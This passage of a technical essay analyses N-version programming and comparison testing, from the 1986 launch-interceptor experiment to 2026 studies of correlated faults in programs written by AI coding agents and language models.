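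### The probability that an agreed answer is wrong

Suppose a tester accepts an answer only when all N versions give it, and suppose for now that all wrong answers to the same input are identical. On an input with difficulty θ, meaning that a randomly drawn version fails on it with probability θ, all N versions are wrong with probability θᴺ and all are right with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging over the inputs gives

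P(wrong, given that all agree) = E[θᴺ] / (E[θᴺ] + E[(1 − θ)ᴺ]).

In the earlier example, θ is 0.6 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. With three versions, a million inputs would on average divide as follows.

| | Hard inputs | Easy inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree on the right answer | 640 | 987,033 | 987,673 |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 2,160 | practically 0 | 2,160 |
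| The versions disagree | 7,200 | 2,967 | 10,167 |

About 0.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. That is about a third of the 0.7% error rate of a single version, and the tester has to examine only 1% of the inputs by hand. But if the versions had the same average failure rate and failed independently, only about 1 agreed answer in 3 million would be wrong.

On the hard inputs, a single version is wrong 60% of the time, but when three versions agree, their answer is wrong 77% of the time. Agreement makes an answer less trustworthy whenever θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is above one half. The overall figure looks reassuring only because easy inputs are so common, and a tester who sees three matching outputs usually can't tell whether the input was easy or hard.

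The choice of test inputs therefore affects how often agreed answers are right. Good testers look for hard cases, such as coincident points and values at the edge of a range. If half of the test inputs were hard, the same programs would be wrong on 17% of the answers they agreed on.

Requiring more versions to agree reduces the number of wrong answers that are accepted. With ten versions, only about 0.006% of agreed answers are wrong. But the ten versions agree on only about 60 of the 10,000 hard inputs, and 98% of those answers are wrong.

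A θ of 0.6 is a pessimistic assumption. The worst inputs in the 1986 experiment made 8 of the 27 versions fail, a θ of about 0.3. At that θ, three versions that agree are wrong about 7% of the time, even if all wrong answers match.

### When wrong answers differ

Versions that fail often give different wrong answers. If a failing version gives wrong answer j with probability wⱼ, the probability that three versions all fail with the same answer is θ³ × Σwⱼ³. For m equally likely wrong answers, the sum is 1/m². The table applies this formula to the same three versions.

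| Wrong answers on a hard input | Agreed answers that are wrong, hard inputs | Agreed answers that are wrong, all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| always identical | 77% | 1 in 460 |
| two, equally common | 46% | 1 in 1,800 |
| one given half the time, the rest never matching | 30% | 1 in 3,700 |
| ten, equally common | 3% | 1 in 46,000 |
| a hundred, equally common | 0.03% | 1 in 4.6 million |

A yes-or-no output always belongs in the first row. For numbers and text, the third row shows that the range of possible values can be misleading. Even if a program can print billions of different numbers, a large share of the agreed answers on hard inputs will be wrong if half of the failing versions calculate the same number from a shared misconception. How much the wrong answers are expected to vary depends on why the programs fail. Slips in the code tend to produce different wrong values, while a common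 misreading of the specification tends to produce the same one.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that, before testing, a similar fault appeared in as many as 14 of the 20 NASA programs. If 14 of 20 programs give the same wrong answer to an input, all three programs will agree on it in 32% of the possible triples. For one fault, the number of programs giving the same wrong answer varied, so a tester couldn't rely on a fixed number of programs to disagree.

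### Finding a fault needs only one disagreement

Every shared error harms someone who uses the agreed answers, for instance as consensus labels. Shared errors do less harm to a tester looking for faults, because a single disagreement between versions may reveal a fault that has already caused a hundred identical wrong outputs.

Brilliant and Knight first concluded from the 1986 results that comparison testing would be dangerous for critical software. They reconsidered after examining the faults one by one. Pairs of faults that always caused identical failures were very rare. Much more often, two faults caused identical failures on some inputs and separate failures on others.

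They modelled what happens next. Suppose one version contains fault A and the other contains fault B, and the tester corrects each fault as soon as a disagreement exposes it. On a random input, let

- a be the probability that A causes a wrong output that the other version doesn't match,
- b be the probability that only B causes a failure,
- c be the probability that both cause the same wrong output.

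The first disagreement takes 1/(a + b) inputs on average. With probability b/(a + b) it exposes only B. Once B is gone, nothing can match A's wrong outputs any more, and A takes another 1/(a + c) inputs to appear. The average number of inputs needed to find A is therefore

1/(a + b) + [b/(a + b)] × 1/(a + c).

A perfect oracle would need 1/(a + c) inputs on average to find A's fault. Suppose that each fault causes a failure on 1 input in 1,000, so the oracle would need 1,000 inputs. If half of A's failures match B's, comparing the two programs takes 1,500 inputs on average to find A's fault. If 90% match, it takes 5,500, and if 99% match, about 50,000. If all of them match and B has no other failures, comparison will never find either fault.

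Comparing two versions can reveal a fault in one even if the other fails on all the same inputs, provided the other also fails on more. In the 1986 experiment, the forgotten 180-degree case made one version fail on 231 inputs in a million and another on 37 of those same inputs. If their wrong outputs matched on the shared failures and neither version had other faults, comparing them would first expose the worse version, on one of the 194 inputs where it failed alone. Once that version was corrected, the other's failures would show up as disagreements. Finding the second fault would take about 32,000 inputs on average, including those used to find the first, compared with 27,000 with a perfect oracle.

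This reasoning works only while there are disagreements left to find. Saglietti and Ehrenberger analysed the reliability of comparison-tested systems on the assumption that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. Brilliant and Knight accepted that this is probably true when testing begins, but not after testing has removed the disagreements. For example, two versions might each have separate faults that affect 1 input in 1,000 and a shared fault that affects 1 in 100,000. At first they disagree about 200 times as often as they fail identically. Once the tester has corrected the separate faults, the versions never disagree, but both still fail on 1 input in 100,000. The tester would see the same long run of agreement at the end of testing whether or not the shared fault existed.

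Shared faults are most likely when a new release of a program is compared with the previous one, or a program with its adaptation for another machine, because the two usually have most of their code in common. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance* examines comparison testing for both purposes, and lists the correlation between the versions' failures among the main influences on its cost and efficiency. Agreement can show that a change has not altered the output, but it is weak evidence that the output was right to begin with.

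### What comparison missed in practice

The reactor protection project PODS and a follow-up to it provide the most favourable figures. In *PODS*, Bishop, Esp and colleagues studied how several development techniques, including the use of more than one version, affect reliability. Two of the three programs shared two of the faults they found. A test that compared only those two programs might have missed the shared faults, but the third program could disagree.

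According to Bishop, comparison testing in the follow-up found 31 of 33 distinct faults. The researchers then found the other two by comparing the corrected programs with the original project's final programs, which they had regarded as perfect. One was a small numerical error within the permitted tolerance, and the other was arguably a legitimate reading of the specification.

The same comparison also exposed a fault that all the supposedly perfect programs shared, which came from an incorrect acceptance test. Those programs had passed the test and agreed with one another, so the fault came to light only when they were compared with programs from outside the original group. The comparison would have missed any fault common to both groups. Such a fault would not be counted among the 33, so the true detection rate could be lower than 31 in 33.

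Leveson, Stephen Cha, Knight and Timothy Shimeall (1990) compared voting with self-checks, using launch interceptor programs. A self-check is code that tests whether a program's own results make sense, for example by confirming that a calculated distance is not negative. Twenty-four programmers wrote checks, first from the specification alone and then while consulting an existing program. In Bishop's account, comparison found 18 of 27 faults, as many as the more laborious alternative.

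But the two methods did not find all the same faults. Some self-checks exposed faults that had gone unnoticed when 28 versions ran on a million inputs. The researchers attributed this to the fact that the checks could examine values inside the program, whereas a voter compares only the final outputs, which may mask an internal error. However, some programmers wrote much better self-checks than others, some put potentially useful checks where they could not catch the error, and many of the checks raised false alarms.

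In an earlier study of a different program, Leveson and Shimeall also found that comparison was as good as any other method they tried, but it detected only 123 of 270 faults.

Bishop suggests that differences in procedure explain part of the gap between these results and the 31 out of 33 in the PODS follow-up. In the follow-up, the researchers examined all three programs whenever there was any disagreement. The other two studies counted a fault as detected only if a majority outvoted the faulty program. Suppose versions A and B give the same wrong answer and C gives the right one. A majority vote marks C as faulty and leaves the shared fault in place, while an investigation of all three programs can find it. Three different wrong answers produce no majority, but they would still prompt an investigation. The PODS researchers also corrected faults and reran the tests, which revealed faults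 that earlier ones had hidden.

When programs disagree during testing, the tester should not simply accept the majority answer, but should treat even a single differing output as possibly correct. This requires examining more programs for each disagreement.

### Correct programs that disagree

A disagreement doesn't prove that any version has a fault. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that correct versions can produce completely different outputs when their decisions depend on rounded numbers.

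Suppose a program must open a valve if one third of a reading, multiplied by three, is at least 1, and the reading is exactly 1. Two versions keep four decimal places. One divides first, gets 0.3333, multiplies by three to get 0.9999, and leaves the valve closed. The other multiplies first, gets 3, divides by three to get 1, and opens the valve. Both followed the specification to the available precision, but a difference of 0.0001 led them to opposite actions.

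Counting anything above 0.999 as reaching the limit settles this case but creates the same problem at 0.999, where one version may calculate 0.9991 and another 0.9989. Any rule that turns a number into a yes or a no has a threshold, and two slightly different results can fall on opposite sides of it. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to guarantee consistent results when versions compare numbers calculated with finite precision. A voting system can therefore fail to find a majority even when none of its versions has failed.

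Every programmer in the 1986 experiment received the same rounding function for comparisons, which was meant to limit such disagreements. The function could make them less frequent but could not rule them out, so ORA's objection to the gold program has some merit.

One solution is for the versions to agree on a value at a cross-check point before any of them acts on it, but such points can make the designs less diverse, as in the UCLA study.

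Many working systems can tolerate the problem. Bishop notes that if two versions disagree about whether a reactor has just crossed a safety limit, either answer is acceptable, and the readings will soon move clear of the limit. Disagreement would delay a launch decision by only a few cycles, because fresh radar data keep arriving. Railway signalling programs mostly avoid the problem because their inputs are already in one of two states.

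When programs are tested by comparing their outputs, somebody has to investigate each disagreement. Suppose rounding makes two versions disagree on 1 input in 10,000, and faults make them disagree on 1 in a million. Then about 99% of the disagreements are false alarms. This share rises as the programs improve, so comparison testing becomes more tedious just as the remaining faults become harder to find. The tester can ignore small differences in numerical outputs, but a wide tolerance also hides small errors, like the one in the PODS follow-up. A tolerance doesn't help when the output is yes or no.

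### Problems with several right answers

Some specifications allow more than one correct output even with perfect arithmetic. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where a signalling program may stop either train and let the other pass. Two correct versions can therefore produce different outputs, and the system needs some way to choose between them.

Voting on each signal separately can give a worse result than any single version would. If three trains are waiting at a junction that only one may enter, three correct versions might each give a green signal to a different train. Each train then gets one green signal and two reds, so the voter stops all three. To avoid this, the voter has to choose among complete sets of outputs.

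A tester has the same problem with a program that finds the shortest route between two towns when several routes are equally short. If the tester accepts only the route that the most programs return, correct programs that return a different one will fail the test. It is safer to check that each route is valid and compare only the lengths. The validity check also catches any invalid route that several programs agree on, but writing it requires knowledge of the particular problem, which simple comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

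### Compilers, where shared errors seem to be rare

Compilers, which translate program text into machine instructions, are the best counterexample to the experiments with student programs. Dozens of separately developed compilers exist for C. One group of researchers spent most of three years generating random C programs, translating each with several compilers, running the results and comparing them. They reported about 300 bugs but never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result.

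The objection that Knight and Leveson raised to the early reactor studies largely doesn't apply to this evidence. Because the researchers compared several compilers, two that shared a wrong answer would have disagreed with the rest, and the researchers would have noticed. Only an error common to all the compilers, or one that misled the researchers about which side was right, could have stayed hidden. If each of the 300 bugs counts as a separate trial, finding no shared errors is still compatible with a true shared-error rate of up to about 1% (at 95% confidence).

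The researchers had half expected to find shared errors, because many compiler writers learn from the same textbooks, and a flawed description of an algorithm could have spread to several products. They attributed the result to the location of the bugs, most of which were deep in the optimizer, the part that rewrites a program to make it faster. Each compiler optimizes its own internal representation of the program, and the difficulties there have little to do with the wording of the C standard. In the launch interceptor programs, by contrast, much of the difficulty came directly from the geometry that everybody had to implement.

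The form of the output probably helps too. An optimizer bug can corrupt almost any step of a calculation, so two unrelated bugs would rarely produce the same final number. Compiler testing is therefore near the bottom of the table of wrong answers, while a yes-or-no launch decision is at the top.

The tests also left out some difficult and seldom-used language features, such as the control of floating-point rounding, where compiler writers depend more directly on the standard and might misread it in the same way. In earlier work, the group had tested volatile, a feature that restricts how a compiler may optimize access to a variable. Every compiler sometimes compiled it incorrectly, but the researchers had not checked whether the compilers failed on the same programs.

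When all the compilers agree with each other but contradict the standard, it isn't always clear whether the compilers or the standard should change. For example, one C expression takes the remainder after dividing the smallest representable integer by −1. The 1999 standard appeared to define the result, but most compilers treated it as undefined, and the committee changed the next standard to match them. Agreement could decide what counted as correct there because the language's users depend on what its compilers do. Whether a reactor is safe, however, doesn't depend on whether three programs agree that it is.

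The compilers also have to be separate products. Many C++ compilers use the same commercially supplied front end, the part that reads and interprets the program's text. If two of them misread a line in the same way, the shared front end is the most likely cause.

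## The 1986 experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Unlike compiler writers, everyone who writes a launch interceptor program has to solve the same geometry problems. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents to find out whether the agents' programs would also fail on the same inputs. A coding agent combines a language model with software, called a harness, that lets the model read files, run the code it writes and correct it.

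The researchers ran 23 models across five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model attempted the problem once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

### What the researchers kept and what they changed

The agents worked from the same materials as the students: the original specification, fifteen sample inputs with their correct outputs, and the function for comparing real numbers to a limited precision. A short prompt described these files and the program to write, but did not suggest an algorithm. The researchers also kept the acceptance test of 200 random inputs, the test run of a million more, and the strict definition of failure.

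Forty-eight attempts passed the acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. All six Cursor attempts passed, but only 8 of the 15 Gemini attempts did. The software researcher Derek Jones points out on his blog, Shape of Code, that the agents had no chance to repair rejected programs. In an ordinary project, someone would have sent the crash report back and asked for a correction.

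Ron and his co-authors wrote a new oracle, a reference program in Python, and checked it with 82 tests of the specification's boundary cases. Twenty-seven of the agents' versions agreed with it on all one million inputs, so any error in the oracle's output on those inputs must also appear in the output of all 27.

The inputs also differed, because the new experiment drew them uniformly from the permitted range instead of following a realistic pattern. The same fault can therefore cause many more failures in one experiment than in the other, so comparing their failure counts directly is risky.

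### Eighteen versions that failed on the same inputs

More than half of the agents' versions never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student programs. But the agents' other 21 versions did not fail independently. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's test rejects independence with a z-score of 29.

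The observed count is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times in 1986, which makes the agents' versions look less dependent than the students'. However, one very unreliable version distorts the ratio. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and by chance alone that many failures would overlap with other versions' failures about 85 times. Leaving it out reduces the prediction from 115 to 31. The observed count stays at 429, because other versions still fail together on all those inputs, so the ratio rises to about 14. (Leaving out the worst student program could change the 1986 ratio too.)

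Ron and colleagues also counted coincident failures within each language and found 419 each for Python, Rust and Pascal. Three separate sets of inputs would have added up to more than 1,200, but the overall count was 429, so programs in the three languages must have failed on nearly all the same inputs.

The other published figures make it possible to work out how many times each version failed. The table is a reconstruction from those figures.

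| Number of versions | Languages | Failures per version | Failures on the shared 419 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 11 Python, 9 Rust, 7 Pascal | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 Rust, 4 Pascal, 4 Python | 419 | 419 |
| 1 | Pascal | 969 | 419 |
| 1 | Python | 10,469 | 419 |
| 1 | Python | 435 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 Pascal, 1 Python | 10 | 0 |

Eighteen versions fail on the same 419 inputs, and sixteen of those versions fail on no others. The last two versions in the table share their 10 failures, which brings the total to 429. This arrangement reproduces the published average for single versions, the results for voting and the number of pairs whose failures match exactly.

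In the 1986 experiment, no input made more than 8 of the 27 programs (30%) fail. In the repeat with AI coding agents, 419 inputs each made 18 of the 48 programs (38%) fail.

Using a different language or agent made little difference to whether two versions failed on the same inputs. The researchers calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of versions, which is possible only if both versions failed at least once. Of the 146 such pairs written in different languages, 81 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of pairs in the same language. The same was true of 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same agent. These percentages are less informative than the number of pairs suggests, because nearly all the exact matches come from the same sixteen versions.

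### A circle that is too large

Most of the faulty versions went wrong on two of the fifteen launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three radar points, with a set number of other points between them, fit inside a circle of a given radius. To decide this, a program needs the *minimum enclosing circle*, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three.

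The smallest circle containing three points is the same as their circumcircle if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. In an obtuse triangle, the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (−4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2) fit within a radius limit of 4.5, because a circle centred on (0, 0) with radius 4 passes through the first two and contains the third. Their circumcircle has its centre at (0, −3) and a radius of 5, so a program that uses it gives the wrong answer.

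One faulty version, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Pascal, first checked that no two points were further apart than twice the radius limit. The example passes this check, since the longest distance between its points is 8 and twice the limit is 9. The program would then calculate the circumcircle and reach the wrong answer.

With these three points, the mistake can affect the output only if the limit is at least 4 and less than 5. Even then, it may not, because Condition 9 holds if any set of three points is too spread out to fit, so misjudging one set changes nothing if another doesn't fit. This probably explains why such a basic mistake caused only 419 failures in a million inputs, and why so many faulty versions passed the acceptance test. If the 200 test inputs resembled the later ones, a version with only this fault had a 92% chance of passing.

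The mistake always makes the circle too large, so two programs with this mistake will misjudge the same sets of points in the same way. Their wrong outputs will normally match.

### Whether the specification was to blame

Ron and colleagues say in their introduction that most of the errors "can be traced back to weaknesses in the specification", and they say something similar in their conclusion. But in their analysis of the faults, they identify only one ambiguity, in conditions 3 and 10, which compare an angle with a threshold.

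Some versions measured the angle itself and others measured the rest of the full turn. The two methods always agree in exact arithmetic, but they can disagree when the program treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Suppose the program ignores differences of less than one part in 10,000 and tests whether an angle of 0.1414 radians is below a threshold of 0.1416. The difference of 0.0002 is more than one part in 1,000, so the first method finds the condition true. The second method compares 6.1418 with 6.1416. The difference is still 0.0002, but that is only about one part in 30,000, so the program treats the numbers as equal and finds the condition false.

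This is the consistent comparison problem again, and it is debatable whether the versions that disagreed with the oracle were wrong.

The ambiguity about angles can account for at most 10 of the 429 coincident failures. The eight Rust versions that failed did so only on conditions 9 and 14, and all eight failed on the same 419 inputs. Those inputs must therefore expose the circle mistake or something very close to it.

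The researchers attribute the remaining faults to ordinary programming errors. One version used a wrong formula for the radius of a circle. Another measured the distance to a line segment when the specification called for the distance to an infinite line. Others did not check whether a condition applied.

A clearer specification might still have prevented most of the failures. The requirement that three points fit inside a circle of a given radius has only one meaning, but it doesn't say how to test whether they fit. Adding the words "smallest circle that contains them" might have stopped agents from using the circumcircle. The paper's abstract refers to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous", and the evidence supports "hard" rather than "ambiguous". Knight and Leveson reached a similar conclusion about the students' shared mistakes.

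### What voting achieved

The 48 versions can form 17,296 groups of three, and the researchers calculated the result of a majority vote for each. The table gives their results, except for the third row, which follows from the reconstruction above.

| | Single version | Vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Share with 419 or more failures | 40% | 31% |
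| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues call their results "the strongest evidence to date" that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting reduced failures by a factor of three on average, but one version, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-version average.

Of the mean of 387 failures per version, about 230 were on inputs where no other version failed, and voting removed all of these. The other 157 were shared between versions, and voting reduced them only to 131. Without the worst version, voting would lower the mean from 173 to 123, a factor of 1.4. The corresponding factor for the student programs was 11 without their worst version and 19 with it.

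The rise from 56% to 68% is also less impressive than it looks. About 60% of the groups contain at least two versions that never failed, so they would always give the right answer however similar the faulty versions were. Only the remaining 9% were always right because their faulty versions failed on different inputs.

Nearly a third of the groups contain two or three of the eighteen versions that share the 419 failures. In those groups, the vote fails exactly as often as a typical faulty version does alone. A single version picked at random has a 40% chance of failing at least 419 times per million inputs. Voting among three versions reduces that chance only to 31%.

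Five versions would reduce it to 27% and the mean number of failures to about 111. Adding versions helps slowly because 38% of the versions fail on the shared inputs, so a small sample often has a faulty majority. A vote among all 48 versions would always be right, with a majority of 30 to 18 on the shared inputs.

Ron and colleagues say that their results confirm Hatton's claim that several versions are useful even if their failures are correlated. But Hatton compared several versions with one good version at the same total cost, and the experiment didn't include such a version. One obvious way to spend that budget on a single version would have been to test it more. The worst version failed on about 1% of inputs, so it had about a 12% chance of passing 200 of them. If the acceptance test had used 1,000 inputs, the chance would have been about 1 in 37,000. A test of 10,000 inputs would also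 have rejected a version with the circle mistake 98% of the time.

These tests need an oracle, which the researchers had but many projects don't. Someone who can't test that thoroughly can inexpensively guard against an exceptionally bad version by having coding agents write two more and voting among the three. In this experiment, voting protected well against such versions but very little against the mistake that many versions shared.

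The versions would have been more useful for testing than for voting. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups where the vote fails on the shared inputs, one version gives the right answer, so a tester who investigated the disagreement could find the circle mistake. For future research, Ron and colleagues suggest using correlated faults to help people find and fix unclear parts of a specification.

All these figures come from one small geometric program, but work on other problems has also found limited gains. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among three versions raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.90. Almeida and colleagues found that pairs of model-written programs were more reliable than single ones but still had correlated failures.

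### Reruns and replies

A few days before Jones wrote about the experiment, Martyn Thomas raised the same concern on a system safety mailing list. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) commented on a different paper about writing several versions with language models. He recalled Knight and Leveson's view that people with similar training make similar mistakes, and suggested that language models might have the same weakness. He hoped for more research before anyone claimed the technique was good enough for safety applications.

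The new results are consistent with his suggestion but don't establish the cause. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data overlap and that some of the models are related. The agents may have used the wrong circle because they learned from the same material, or because anyone could easily make that mistake on this problem.

Jones thought the agents' programs had much lower error rates than the students', but he was reluctant to conclude that agents write more reliable code than people. Later experiments with people had also produced lower error rates, so he suspected that the 1986 results were poor because the programmers were students. This is doubtful because the programmers in the very successful Hong Kong project were undergraduates. The size of the difference between the agents and the 1986 students also depends on the measure. Far more of the agents' versions never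 failed, but their average of 387 failures is more than half the students' 698. The two experiments also used different inputs.

Jones also reran some of the programs, using data Javier Ron had sent him. In June, Shape of Code reported that 14 of 59 programs had failed exactly 421 times. He ran two of them, one from Claude Code in Rust and one from Codex in Pascal, on five new sets of a million random inputs. Failure counts ranged from 372 to 452, and in four of the five runs the two programs' counts differed by one or two. He concluded that their coding mistakes were slightly different. So versions that failed on identical inputs in the original run may not be equivalent, but they are similar enough that voting between them would achieve almost nothing.

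Jones's data do not exactly match the paper's. They cover more programs than the 48 that Ron and colleagues analysed, and they include faulty Codex programs, whereas the paper reports no failures among the Codex versions it admitted. His counts of coincident failures within each language are slightly higher, at 424 to 426 instead of 419. The exact numbers in the reconstruction may therefore need correcting, but both sets of figures show a large group of programs with almost the same failures.

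In October, Jones tested how much the results depend on the inputs. The original experiment drew each coordinate uniformly between −100 and 100. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes reruns in which some values were more likely than others, so the points tended to lie closer together. When the average distance between two points fell from 104 to 73, the failure rate rose to 3.9 times the original. Changing only the random numbers had altered the counts by about 10% to 20%.

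The circle mistake might cause more failures when points lie closer together because fewer sets are then clearly too spread out to fit, so a misjudged set is more likely to decide the result. But Jones warned that clustering could make other mistakes rarer, and one Python program he tested did not follow the pattern. He measured how often individual programs failed, not how often they failed together. If programs with the shared mistake fail four times as often on clustered points, a vote in which most programs have the mistake will too. An average of 131 failures per million could then be several times too low for a system whose radar echoes arrive in clusters.

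These reruns used the original programs, so they can't show whether newer models would make the same mistake. Jones had suggested in June that code from language models might not need to be as reliable as compiler output if vendors could keep their models' mistakes from being correlated. In this experiment, models from different vendors still made correlated mistakes.

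## Whether changing the model, language or prompt makes failures differ

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment and found that programs from different agents and in different languages made the same mistake, but they tested only one problem. Two studies from July 2026 looked at more problems and many more programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues varied the model, the language and the prompt, and measured how much voting helped. Almeida and colleagues compared pairs of model-written programs with pairs written by people.

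### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step first, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts with every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 programs per problem. The comparison excluded the 40.8% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests. On average, each problem had ten standard tests and about 21 edge-case tests, which used inputs such as the largest permitted values.

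The researchers started with 1,651 problems and used an existing collection of programs from six models to drop 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy. They also dropped 255 with short solutions and six with more than one right answer. The remaining problems produce enough varied failures to compare, but they aren't typical. Voting adds little when nearly every program is right and can't help when nearly every program is wrong, so its average gain over all 1,651 problems would probably be smaller.

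To measure overlap, the researchers compared programs two at a time. Suppose two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. If each program's failures fell on the tests at random, the two would share F₁F₂/T failures on average. The overlap score Z measures how many standard deviations the observed number of shared failures, O, lies above that average:

Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))].

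For example, if two programs each fail two of ten tests, they would share 0.4 failures on average if their failures were independent. Z is 3 if they fail the same two tests and −0.75 if they share no failures.

The average Z score was 2.04 on the standard tests, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. On the edge cases, the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that failures coincide more on difficult inputs, but much of this increase may come from the formula. Z equals the ordinary correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it tends to be larger when there are more tests. If all ten standard tests counted, the correlation was about 0.68 on the standard tests and 0.77 on the edge cases. If the correlation had stayed at 0.68, Z would still have risen to about 3.0 because there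 were more edge cases than standard tests.

The score is also calculated as if all tests were equally hard. A high Z counts against voting, but it doesn't prove that two models made the same mistake, because it may only reflect the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Scoring the edge cases separately removes only some of this variation.

The researchers looked for shared mistakes by inspecting about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. The researchers took this as a sign that failures that look diverse may not be. That is true of the reasoning behind the programs, but programs that share a fault do not always fail together, as the students' cosine mistake showed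 in 1986.

### How much each change helped

Nogueira and colleagues counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test, and applied the same rule to groups of programs that voted on each test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

They compared these gains with those expected if the versions failed independently. *Redundancy effectiveness* is the improvement that voting achieves over the group's average member, divided by the improvement it would achieve if each member's failures were spread randomly across the tests. The result was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so voting achieved less than half of the improvement possible with independent failures. The rounded figures imply that independent failures would have raised reliability to roughly 0.93 with three versions and 0.95 with five.

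This standard is demanding because it too assumes that all tests are equally hard. Even versions written with no influence on one another would usually not meet it.

The table shows how effective voting is when all the versions in a group share a model, language or prompt, and when at least two of them differ.

| | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
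|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most. For all twelve models, adding programs from other models to the vote helped more than adding programs from the same model. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for something unconventional. The model also affected how similar the code was more than the prompt did. On a 0-to-1 measure of textual and structural similarity, C++ programs from the same model averaged 0.76 and those from different models 0.55, while sharing a prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03.

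Groups from a single model gained less from voting than mixed groups of three, but they were more reliable, at 0.92 against 0.90. The researchers attribute this to strong models passing the admission tests more often and so supplying more of the single-model groups.

The choice of model therefore mattered more than the mixture. The best pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, so adding another model would not have helped someone who already knew which was best. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in failures of any pair, with a Z of 0.80. Voting among their programs captured 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five.

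The small overall gain also shows that faulty programs cluster on certain problems. If 88% of the programs for every problem were reliable, at least 96% of three-version groups would be reliable, even if all the faulty programs failed identically, because two reliable programs always outvote a faulty one. The actual figure was 90%, so on some problems the faulty programs must often have been in the majority. Hard problems therefore have the same effect here as hard inputs do within a single problem.

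The reliability of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts. Of all the programs generated, 40.2% passed every test, while 19.0% passed the three admission tests and then failed a later one. About a third of the admitted programs were therefore faulty, rather than the 12% that 0.88 implies. Averaging problem by problem, as the paper does, could lower that share, but not below 19%. The reliability figures may cover only the standard tests, in which case reliability on the full set would be lower.

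Mixing models can help much more when tests are available to pick out a correct program. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, gave ten small open models 525 bugs from real Java projects and counted a bug as fixed if a model's program passed the project's tests. The best model fixed 112 bugs with ten attempts at each. The ten models fixed 205 different bugs between them, but with a hundred attempts at each.

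To make a fairer comparison, the researchers chose only ten candidates per bug from the combined pool. They fixed 164 bugs by choosing candidates whose code differed as much as possible, but only 25 by choosing those that most resembled the rest. They call this a "popularity trap". They compared the programs' text and not their outputs, and choosing ten near-copies wastes most of the ten chances, so this isn't a test of majority voting. But it does show that these models' abilities differed enough to be useful, and that choosing similar code was a poor way to exploit the difference.

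### Pairs of programs for three contest problems

Almeida and colleagues chose three problems from the archive of human programs that van der Meulen used. One was 3n+1, the problem about number sequences. The other two involve n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. A program for Factovisors must decide whether m divides n!, and one for Factors and Factorials must factor n! into primes. Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs for each problem in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

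The researchers analysed pairs of programs as 1-out-of-2 systems. Like van der Meulen, they divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs, and removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how this ratio changed.

| Problem | Average failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
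| Factovisors | 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 10⁻⁵ | 2,093 | 1,206 | not given | 100,000 |

For the two problems with complete figures, pairing a human program with a model program worked best. Mixing languages also sometimes helped a great deal. On 3n+1, at an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairing a C++ program with a Java program gave a ratio of 44,378 for models and 193 for people. The ratio for models is more than twice the 20,000 that independence would give. On Factovisors, at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same pairing gave 349 for models and 817 for people.

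Almeida and colleagues conclude that models are a cheap source of useful diversity, especially alongside human programs. They also warn that the largest ratios can be misleading, because a single kind of fault may dominate a pool once most faulty programs have been removed, but they understate the problem.

### How identical failures can produce a huge ratio

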